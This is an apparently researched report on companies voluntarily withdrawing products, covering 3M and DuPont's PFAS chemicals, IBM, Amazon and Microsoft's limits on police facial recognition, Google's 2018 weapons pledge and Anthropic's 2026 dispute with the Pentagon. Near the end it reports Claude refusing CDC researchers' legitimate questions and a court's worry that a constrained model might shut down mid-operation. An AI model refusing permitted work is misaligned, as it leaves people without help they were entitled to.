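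PFOA was harder to replace. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reported that DuPont had long relied on 3M for it. DuPont needed PFOA to make Teflon, which *DuPont, Now in the Frying Pan* (Cortese, 2004) called "hugely successful" for the company. After 3M's withdrawal, DuPont began producing PFOA itself in North Carolina. This was an unusual case of replacement by a rival, because the new producer had been 3M's customer. DuPont also had much more to lose than 3M, which gave up only its sales of the ingredient, because stopping would have put the whole Teflon business at risk.

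China was not on Auer's list of possible PFOS producers in 2000. By 2010 its industry was making the chemical and releasing about 70 tonnes a year into the environment, according to an earlier estimate cited in *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This figure covers emissions from factories and users, not production, which was presumably higher. Auer put annual production of the whole PFOS family at less than 5,000 tonnes in 2000. Emissions and production are not directly comparable, but the gap between the two figures suggests that Chinese firms replaced only a small part of what 3M had supplied.

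### PFOS in Americans' blood

The best evidence on exposure comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which takes blood from a representative sample of Americans. *Polyfluoroalkyl Chemicals in the U.S. Population* (Calafat, Wong and colleagues, 2007) analysed 2,094 samples from people aged 12 and over in the 2003–04 round. The table combines survey results, in nanograms per millilitre, from EPA's *PFAS in women* (2025) and two medical studies, *Exploring the relationship between per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances exposure and rheumatoid arthritis* and *Temporal Trend of Serum Perfluorooctanoic Acid and Perfluorooctane Sulfonic Acid*.

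| Chemical, group and measure | Earlier value | Later value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS, women of child-bearing age, median | 24 (1999–2000) | 2.3 (2017–2020) | 90% |
| PFOS, same women, 95th percentile | 50 (1999–2000) | 8.0 (2017–2020) | 84% |
| PFOS, arthritis study's participants, mean | 25.7 (2003–04) | 7.18 (2017–18) | 72% |
| PFOA, adults, geometric mean | 4.5 (1999–2000) | 1.4 (2017–18) | 69% |

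The arthritis study's averages are higher partly because a few heavily exposed people raise the mean but not the median. *PFAS and the US Population*, a fact sheet from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), reports that PFOS levels in the population as a whole fell by more than 85 percent between 1999–2000 and 2017–18.

The women's median PFOS level halved about every five and a half years. By Auer's estimate, it should have halved every four years if they had stopped taking in PFOS altogether in 2000. Either the true half-life is longer or, more likely, people were still taking in some PFOS from old carpets, food and water.

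Geography explains much of the fall. 3M had supplied the PFOS in American carpets and packaging, and the 2002 rules discouraged other companies from reintroducing it. Chinese PFOS mostly served other purposes. In 2016 metal plating and firefighting foam accounted for 81 percent of China's PFOS emissions, most of which went into Chinese water. Production in China therefore did little to sustain exposure in the United States, but it newly exposed people living near Chinese factories and airports.

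However, PFOS in the blood of Norwegian men also began to decline around 2000, according to studies summarised in *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluoroalkyl substances*. A worldwide exit by the dominant producer can explain that decline, but American import rules cannot.

PFOA is a useful comparison because a competitor stepped in to produce it. *Trends in Serum Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substance (PFAS) Concentrations* reports that PFOA in American blood dropped sharply between 1999–2000 and 2003–04, stayed level until 2007–08 and then fell again. PFOS fell rapidly until 2011–12 without a plateau. The PFOA plateau is what one would expect if 3M's exit cut exposure at first and production by DuPont and others then kept it from falling further. Two or three survey rounds cannot prove this, but the figures for PFNA, a relative of PFOA with one more carbon atom, also support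 this explanation. PFNA rose until 2009–10, long after 3M had left.

### How the remaining producers came in

In 2004 the EPA brought a case against DuPont for withholding information about the dangers of PFOA and sought a penalty in the millions. Two years later, eight major companies, including DuPont, joined the agency's PFOA Stewardship Program. They pledged to cut PFOA and related longer chemicals in emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. Participation was voluntary, but the companies shared deadlines, and a company that cut production knew that its main competitors had promised to do the same. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* notes that the companies reported significant progress. It also cites rising levels of a shorter PFAS in water and air, most likely caused by manufacturers' switch to shorter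 molecules.

The programme did not end PFOA production everywhere. In 2016, a year after the elimination date, China still emitted about 75 tonnes of PFOA, 90 percent of it from making fluorinated plastics. Governments had restricted PFOS in 2009 under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, with exemptions for certain uses, and they added PFOA in 2019. China banned PFOS except for authorised uses and ran a phase-out project for the main industries. Its PFOS emissions fell from 49 tonnes in 2016 to 5.2 in 2021, and its PFOA emissions fell from 75 tonnes to 0.31. Ouyang and colleagues stress that the timing fits the restrictions but that they did not measure how much of the fall the restrictions caused, since factories were also adopting new technology.

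### Leaving PFAS altogether

In 2000, 3M gave up one group of PFAS chemicals and kept making the rest. By December 2022, when it announced that it would stop making any PFAS by the end of 2025, the remaining products had sales of about $1.3 billion a year, four times the sales it had given up in 2000. Their operating margin before depreciation was around 16 percent, according to Adhesives Mag, which works out to some $200 million a year. By then 3M was also facing lawsuits over its older products.

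3M met this deadline, by its own account. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reported that the exit had eliminated 1,200 jobs and that 3M still had stock to sell, with PFAS sales of $226 million in the last quarter of 2025. For the PFAS in its other products, 3M had promised only to "work to discontinue" their use by the same date. *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), by the campaign group ChemSec, counted about 14,000 3M products that still contained PFAS in February 2026, after the company had removed them from almost 7,000. Many of the remaining products use bought-in parts such as batteries and circuit boards.

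ChemSec credits 3M with starting a trend, and reports that the German company BASF will leave PFAS by 2028. BASF may have had its own reasons, since manufacturers everywhere had seen what the lawsuits were costing 3M. The future of 3M's plants is also unclear. 3M says in *Information and related resources* (2026) that it may dismantle, repurpose or otherwise dispose of them, and that it is still discussing them with customers and governments. A dismantled plant would be costly to replace, but a buyer could restart one that was still intact.

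## Facial recognition for police: IBM, Amazon and Microsoft since 2020

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition software, although no US federal law required them to. The three were small suppliers in the market they left, unlike 3M, which was the dominant maker of PFOS. Most police departments bought from specialist firms that kept selling.

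In 2020, IBM said it would permanently give up part of its facial recognition business, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a national law. Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions were still in force in mid-2026. IBM's announcement was the broadest, but in 2023 the company agreed to build a system that would include face matching for the British police.

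### How face matching works

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on its Face software describes how facial recognition usually works. The software converts a photograph into a template, a set of numbers representing the face, and compares it with stored templates. In one-to-one matching, a bank might check that a customer's selfie shows the person on an identity card. In one-to-many matching, the software compares one photo with a whole database, which police can use to identify someone recorded by a security camera.

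Each comparison produces a score, and the software reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the faces belong to the same person. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more true ones. False matches become more common as the database grows. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photos will return ten wrong people on average, even if the right person is not in the database.

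Some products also guess a person's gender or age. This is a different task from matching, though the best-known early audits tested it.

### The pressure before June 2020

In 2018 the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini and her colleague Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses gender, including products from IBM and Microsoft. The highest error rate for any product was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji then tested Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, and again found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. A group of researchers cited that result in 2019 when they called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

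Amazon disputed the findings, with some justification, since software that is poor at guessing gender can still be good at matching faces. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had tested matching in 2018, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. The ACLU said those members were disproportionately people of colour. *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year* (Vanian, 2020) reported Amazon's reply that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low. Even if Amazon was right, accuracy depended on a setting that each police department could choose for itself.

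In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger study of matching, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest rate of false matches. NIST warned that such errors could lead to false accusations, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. The study did not include Amazon's software, and by 2024 the company had still not voluntarily submitted its algorithms to NIST.

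The ACLU and dozens of other groups asked Amazon in May 2018 to stop selling facial recognition to governments, and made the same request of Microsoft and Google the following year. Amazon and Microsoft refused. Crockford and Takei wrote for the ACLU that Google, which had published AI principles in 2018, did not supply police departments as far as the organisation knew. AP (2021) reported that Amazon's own workers also pressed the company. Amazon's shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and other surveillance products on 27 May 2020, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Two days earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck, and protests had begun across the country.

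Lawmakers were also beginning to restrict facial recognition. San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already banned it, and Boston was about to. California had prohibited it on police body cameras in October 2019. In February 2020, two senators had introduced a bill to halt federal use until Congress set rules, MeriTalk reported. The police reform bill that House Democrats wrote after Floyd's death included limits on federal officers' use of the technology, according to Michigan Public (2020).

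Amazon and Microsoft therefore had reason to expect some regulation whether they stopped or not. A national law might also suit them better than a growing number of local bans, particularly if they helped to write it.

### Three announcements in four days

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress on 8 June. He said the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM would still support existing clients but would not market, sell or update the products. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest move yet by a big technology company. IBM had reached the decision over several months, so the protests probably affected the timing more than the decision.

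Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. It hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. Groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using the service. Amazon did not mention racial bias or concede that its critics had been right. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, had earlier defended police use of Rekognition, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

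The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights". He also said it had no such customers (*Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, Los Angeles Times, 2020).

| Company | What it stopped | What it still allowed | Exit condition | Police business given up |
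|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Selling and updating "general purpose" facial recognition | Support for existing clients, and any product IBM did not consider general purpose | None | New sales, to police and everyone else |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition, which its terms soon limited to face comparison in criminal investigations | Searches for missing persons, and features other than face comparison | One year at first, then none | Current and future police users of face comparison |
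| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | Some police uses abroad | A national law grounded in human rights | Future sales only |

None of the companies said how much revenue it was giving up. Microsoft was not selling the technology to American police at the time and had turned down a California police department before 2020, so it gave up only possible future sales. Amazon did have police customers. IBM nominally gave up the widest range of buyers, but it could decide for itself which products counted as general purpose.

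### Amazon's year becomes indefinite

On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Reuters (2021) reported that Congress had not passed the law Amazon had hoped for. Amazon gave no reason for the extension and set no new date or condition for ending the moratorium, so it could lift it at any time.

The moratorium was nevertheless still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, on 11 May 2026, almost six years after Amazon announced it. The terms prohibit police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations", except to identify or find missing persons.

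Amazon's original post did not limit the moratorium to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that archived copies of the terms did not mention the moratorium on 24 June 2020 and contained the narrower wording from 26 June onwards. Amazon may have intended the narrower limit all along, or it may have cut back the promise after the headlines. Either way, the public heard that police could not use Rekognition, while the terms still allowed them to use much of it. It is also unclear whether identifying a peaceful protester counts as a criminal investigation.

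This wording mattered in January 2024, when FedScoop found an entry for Rekognition in the Justice Department's list of AI projects. The FBI was in the "initiation" phase of Project Tyr, which would adapt the service to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images and videos. The entry did not mention faces. Neither the department nor Amazon would say whether the FBI could use the face-matching features. An Amazon spokesman said that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false", and pointed out that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces.

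The disclosure does not prove that Amazon broke its promise, and it is unclear whether the promise covers the FBI at all. The terms apply the moratorium to "police departments", which they do not define. They separately define a "law enforcement agency" as a government body mainly concerned with investigating crime and catching and prosecuting offenders. If such an agency uses face comparison in criminal investigations, it must tell the public that it uses the technology, and a trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties.

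Amazon would hardly need these rules if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency, so the wording suggests that federal agencies may be exempt. But Amazon wrote similar rules in early 2020, before the moratorium, and may simply have left them in place for when it ended. When Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies, Amazon sent a statement that did not answer the question. The FBI had started a trial of Rekognition's face matching in 2018, according to an earlier report cited by FedScoop, and the Justice Department would not say what had happened to the trial.

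A former employee, Charles Forrest, made a more serious accusation in a British employment case. He claimed that Amazon had sold Rekognition to the UK police, who had used it on a national database of millions of mugshots. Amazon denied breaching the moratorium. The documents were unverified, and some of the claims treated any use of Amazon's cloud services as a use of Rekognition, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. The same article notes that Amazon had first responded by stressing that its self-imposed moratorium was not a legal obligation.

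Meanwhile, Amazon has found other ways to profit from police technology. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s quiet rise as a power broker in police surveillance* reported in October 2025 that AWS staff had been promoting partner companies' products to police departments, including licence-plate readers from Flock Safety and video search with face tracking from Veritone. AWS earns money when such companies run their software on its servers. Amazon can therefore keep its moratorium on Rekognition and still gain when police buy a similar service from another company. In terms of the two-firm example, Amazon has a substitute for the sales it gave up, so the moratorium costs it less.

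### IBM and the Home Office

IBM's return was easier to document, because the British government publishes its contracts. The Home Office (2023) hired IBM on 28 June 2023, three years and twenty days after Krishna's letter, to build a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. In five stages, IBM takes over and extends fingerprint searches for the police, adds face matching for immigration and passports, and finally adds "facial matching for law enforcement". The contract runs for five years, and the government can extend it by three. The government first published its value as £65.7 million and later corrected that to £54.7 million.

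IBM denied breaking its promise. Its spokesman said the platform was not a general-purpose product and could not process video, which a system would typically need to do to pick out faces in a crowd. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* compared this defence with IBM's September 2020 statement, which called one-to-many matching "the type of facial recognition technology most likely to be used for mass surveillance". The Home Office system will use one-to-many matching. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd".

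Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* points out that IBM had never defined "general purpose". The company may have meant ready-made software that any customer could buy, in which case its promise never covered a system built for one government. Few readers of the letter in 2020 would have guessed that, since Krishna had presented it as a stand against police abuses. IBM probably kept to the letter's wording, but it later supplied the kind of matching it had warned against. According to TechSpot, Krishna's blog post with the letter had apparently disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022.

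One company's refusal might have achieved little here, because the Home Office received two bids for the contract. If IBM had not bid, the government could have hired the other bidder. IBM would have lost the £54.7 million, and British police would probably have had face matching anyway. That explains why IBM's promise was hard to keep, though it does not excuse breaking it, if IBM did.

### Microsoft's wait for a law

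Microsoft has kept its ban and made it more specific. From 21 June 2022, customers had to register and get approval before they could use its software to identify or verify faces, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). Customers who set up the Face service must now agree that it won't be used "by or for" an American police department. The words "or for" mean that a department can't get around the ban by hiring a contractor to run the searches.

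In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to its terms for Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* describes the change as a clarification, because the earlier terms had already prohibited all users from identifying people by their faces. Microsoft also prohibits police anywhere in the world from using its technology to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras. This ban covers more countries than Smith's promise, which applied only to the United States.

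Microsoft's ban is also narrower than it sounds in other ways. The company's guidance refers in one place to "state or local police", so it is unclear whether the ban covers federal agencies, as with Amazon's. Microsoft also approves some uses in criminal justice, such as identifying a suspect whom police have already arrested, if the government has authorised it and the courts are independent. Police abroad may qualify for this approval.

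Microsoft's condition for ending its moratorium has changed too. Smith had promised to wait for a national law, but by June 2026 Microsoft's guidance referred only to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". Under that wording, Microsoft could argue that a state law was enough. It has not done so, and the guidance still described the regulation as yet to come.

Microsoft tried to influence the law it was waiting for. Smith had been calling for regulation for two years before 2020, and a Washington State bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had failed twice. Crockford and Takei accused the company of lobbying for rules that often directly contradicted what civil rights groups wanted. Making a law its condition gave Microsoft a respectable reason to lobby for one, and such a law could also have raised its rivals' costs. But Microsoft had no police sales to protect, and a weak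 law would have helped its rivals at least as much by giving them legal cover.

### No outside audit

Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have kept these promises. In Amazon's 2022 proxy statement, AWS told shareholders that it would suspend any Rekognition customer it determined was breaking the rules, but it did not mention any outside inspector. Microsoft says it decides at its "sole discretion" who may use its face recognition. In 2020 an internal committee reviewed sensitive sales, but Microsoft would not publish the committee's criteria.

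Journalists and campaigners have had to rely on archived web pages, government inventories and a former employee's lawsuit to check the companies' pledges. Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future complained after the FBI disclosure that companies "can decide the barriers of what their word means". IBM's contract became public because of British procurement rules, and Project Tyr because an American executive order required agencies to list their uses of AI. In both cases only the government, as the buyer, had to disclose anything.

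A company caught breaking its promise could face penalties. Shareholders could sue if it lied to them, and an ACLU lawyer suggested that supplying face recognition to the Justice Department might amount to deception. But these penalties apply only to a clear breach, so a company that has defined its promise narrowly can sell a great deal without breaking it.

### The vendors that kept selling

The specialist vendors had no need to take over the market, because they already held most of it. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* relays figures that the *Wall Street Journal* collected at the time:

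| Vendor | Law enforcement customers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Clearview AI | 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada |
| NEC | 20 agencies |
| Idemia | New York's police, the US State Department and others |
| Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security | A handful of US agencies each |

Customer counts are of little use for judging how much each customer used or paid. New York's police force alone probably mattered more to Idemia than dozens of small-town departments would have. There is also no before-and-after count of Amazon's police customers to show how many went to a rival. But a police chief who wanted facial recognition in the summer of 2020 could get it from several established companies.

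Clearview, the vendor with the most police customers, had built its database by copying billions of photos from websites and social media. After the other companies' announcements, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that Clearview would stay in the market and that its technology helped to protect crime victims. In 2023 he said American police had run nearly a million Clearview searches, a figure nobody outside the company had confirmed. Clearview's business depended on police sales, which Amazon could give up and still be one of the largest companies in the world.

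Federal agencies also continued to use facial recognition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and reported in 2021 that 20 of them owned or used the technology. In 2023 it looked at seven agencies that used outside search services and found that they had run about 60,000 searches before requiring any training in facial recognition. These reports do not measure the effect of the moratoria, but they show how much the federal government could do without the three companies. More recently, US immigration officers have used an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people suspected of immigration violations, and Biometric Update traced the app's face-matching technology to NEC.

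Smith had foreseen the problem on the day he announced Microsoft's ban. He said the country would not necessarily be better off if all the responsible companies ceded the market to "those that are not prepared to make a stand", and he used this to argue for a law. Microsoft could equally have used it to justify selling, and deserves some credit for not doing so.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed the others in July 2020, when it said it had stopped using facial recognition in its shops. But Rite Aid used the technology rather than selling it, so its decision did not reduce what police could buy.

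### Axon's body cameras

In June 2019, a year before the three announcements, Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, agreed on its ethics board's advice not to put face matching on its cameras, because the technology was not yet reliable enough. Axon's refusal probably mattered more to the police than Microsoft's did, because Axon already supplied a large share of the cameras officers wore and a department could not easily add face matching to them without its help.

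Axon's refusal lasted about six and a half years. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Axon called the trial early research, not a product launch. It had made better technology its condition for ending the refusal, and face matching had improved since 2019. But it had not agreed in advance on an acceptable error rate or on an outsider to measure it, so it could decide for itself when the technology was ready, much as DuPont could decide when the evidence against CFCs was good enough.

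### How much the companies gave up

Critics said from the start that the companies were giving up little. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future called Amazon's moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt". She predicted that the company would spend the year improving its software and then lobby for weak rules that would let it profit. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights told Verdict in 2021 that it was "not sustainable" to rely on companies' supposed goodwill.

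Greer was right about how little revenue the moratorium would cost Amazon but has so far been wrong about how it would end. Amazon planned a one-year pause in selling face comparison to police departments for criminal investigations, but according to its terms, the pause has now lasted six years. This makes it far longer than Ethyl's moratorium or the biologists'. It has most likely lasted because Amazon would gain few sales by ending it and would certainly attract protests. Its length is therefore weak evidence that a company would stop selling an important product for six years.

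The announcements may have done more good by helping cities and states pass laws. Once companies as prominent as Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling the technology to police and were asking for regulation, police chiefs had a harder time arguing that it needed none. DuPont's 1988 announcement on CFCs had a similar effect on governments. Reuters considered Amazon's moratorium significant because the company had previously defended facial recognition.

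By May 2021 at least seven states had limited government use of facial recognition. The ACLU (2021) listed fifteen cities and towns, from San Francisco to Jackson, Mississippi, that had prohibited police use, as had Virginia and Vermont. Several of these laws predated the companies' announcements, and Boston's was already close to passing. The protests of 2020 would have put pressure on city councils even if the companies had said nothing. The ACLU credited its own campaigns, and Crockford and Takei described Amazon and Microsoft as "playing catch-up". The companies probably made some of the later laws a little easier to pass, but there is no good evidence that any city acted because of the announcements.

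Unlike the companies' moratoria, a city's ban on police use of facial recognition also prevents police from buying it from any vendor, including Clearview. When Amazon extended its moratorium, the ACLU welcomed the decision and in the same statement asked lawmakers to end police use entirely, "regardless which company is selling it".

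## AI for weapons: Google's pledge of 2018 and Anthropic's refusal of 2026

When a company refuses to sell to the armed forces, it turns away the same government that could impose its limit on rivals. Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract. It dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department turned to other suppliers and declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

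### Project Maven and the pledge

Google supplied image recognition for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, some of them senior, signed an open letter against the work, warning that it would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (AI Business, 2018). Dozens of workers resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would not renew the contract.

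Press reports in 2018 put the contract at about $9 million, and leaked emails suggested that Google staff had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. Even $250 million was small for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion. The bigger penalty for selling, in terms of the two-firm example, was that Google would probably lose engineers whom competitors were eager to hire.

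Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, days after confirming it would let the contract lapse. The principles ruled out weapons and anything else designed or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" (City AM, *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*). They also excluded surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

The pledge left Google plenty of military work. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai listed cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue among the areas where this work would continue. Google's cloud chief, Diane Greene, conceded that the company would no longer pursue "certain types of government contracts", but promised the military all the help the guidelines allowed (Greene, 2018, *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*).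 Digital Trends noted that Google could also proceed with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".

The pledge may not even have ruled out Maven. Software that finds a truck in a video does not itself injure anyone, but an officer may use the result to choose a target. Google named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself whether that "directly" facilitates injury. It also set no conditions for ending the pledge and would forfeit nothing by abandoning it.

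### Maven after Google

Google's exit may have delayed Maven, but the Pentagon kept analysing drone footage. Palantir, a data analysis company with long-standing intelligence and military customers, took over a central part of Maven, and other contractors worked on it too. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines images with other intelligence to help officers find targets. A year later it raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion, more than 140 times the reported value of Google's contract. The two contracts cover different work over different periods, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how much the programme grew.

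Google removed the list of excluded uses on 4 February 2025, almost six years and eight months after publishing it. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but its new principles no longer named any use it would refuse.

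The argument about competition was also somewhat valid in 2018, but Google still made the pledge. By 2025, its rivals were selling to the military, and Google could see from Maven that staying out of the project had not kept AI out of targeting. It soon returned to defence work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, and that December Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff.

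### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had never objected to military customers in general. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic received its own two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Strictly speaking, Anthropic was refusing to start something rather than adopting a moratorium, and the refusal was unrelated to its separate promises about pausing model development.

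In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded access to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

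The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so a breach would probably have become known only through a leak or an official disclosure.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should decide on such uses. Anthropic wanted a promise that would outlast the current officials' intentions, and the department objected to any supplier having such a promise, so neither gave way even though the department said it had no plans for these uses.

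### The deadline of 27 February

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

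Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Amodei was hardly neutral, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI. But Hegseth had ordered in January that every departmental contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". Suppliers that signed under this policy presumably accepted the clause, whatever safeguards they also negotiated.

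Replacing Claude took longer than signing a new supplier. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reported that the department set a deadline of 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement, to end all activities involving Anthropic. In the meantime, other parts of the government sought access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software and that competitors apparently could not match. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it in April.

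### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Court** | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
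| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| **Retaliation for speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Position in November 2026** | Permanent injunction against the designation | Still in force |

Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. The department's justification was a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the department had conceded that Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Lin's order cites an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a contract. She also struck down Hegseth's wider ban on contractors.

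The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had acted within his authority. The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks rather than to Anthropic's public statements. It also held that FASCSA does not require the supplier to be malicious, but the dissenting judge disagreed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

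Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

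### The department's case against supplier limits

An officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know that it will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. This could happen even if Anthropic has no access to Claude after delivery, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before handing it over. Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach into military systems therefore addresses only part of the department's concern.

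The evidence that it had happened was thin, however. The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also said that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The only evidence of this in the California record was a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had assured the department that Anthropic had no objection.

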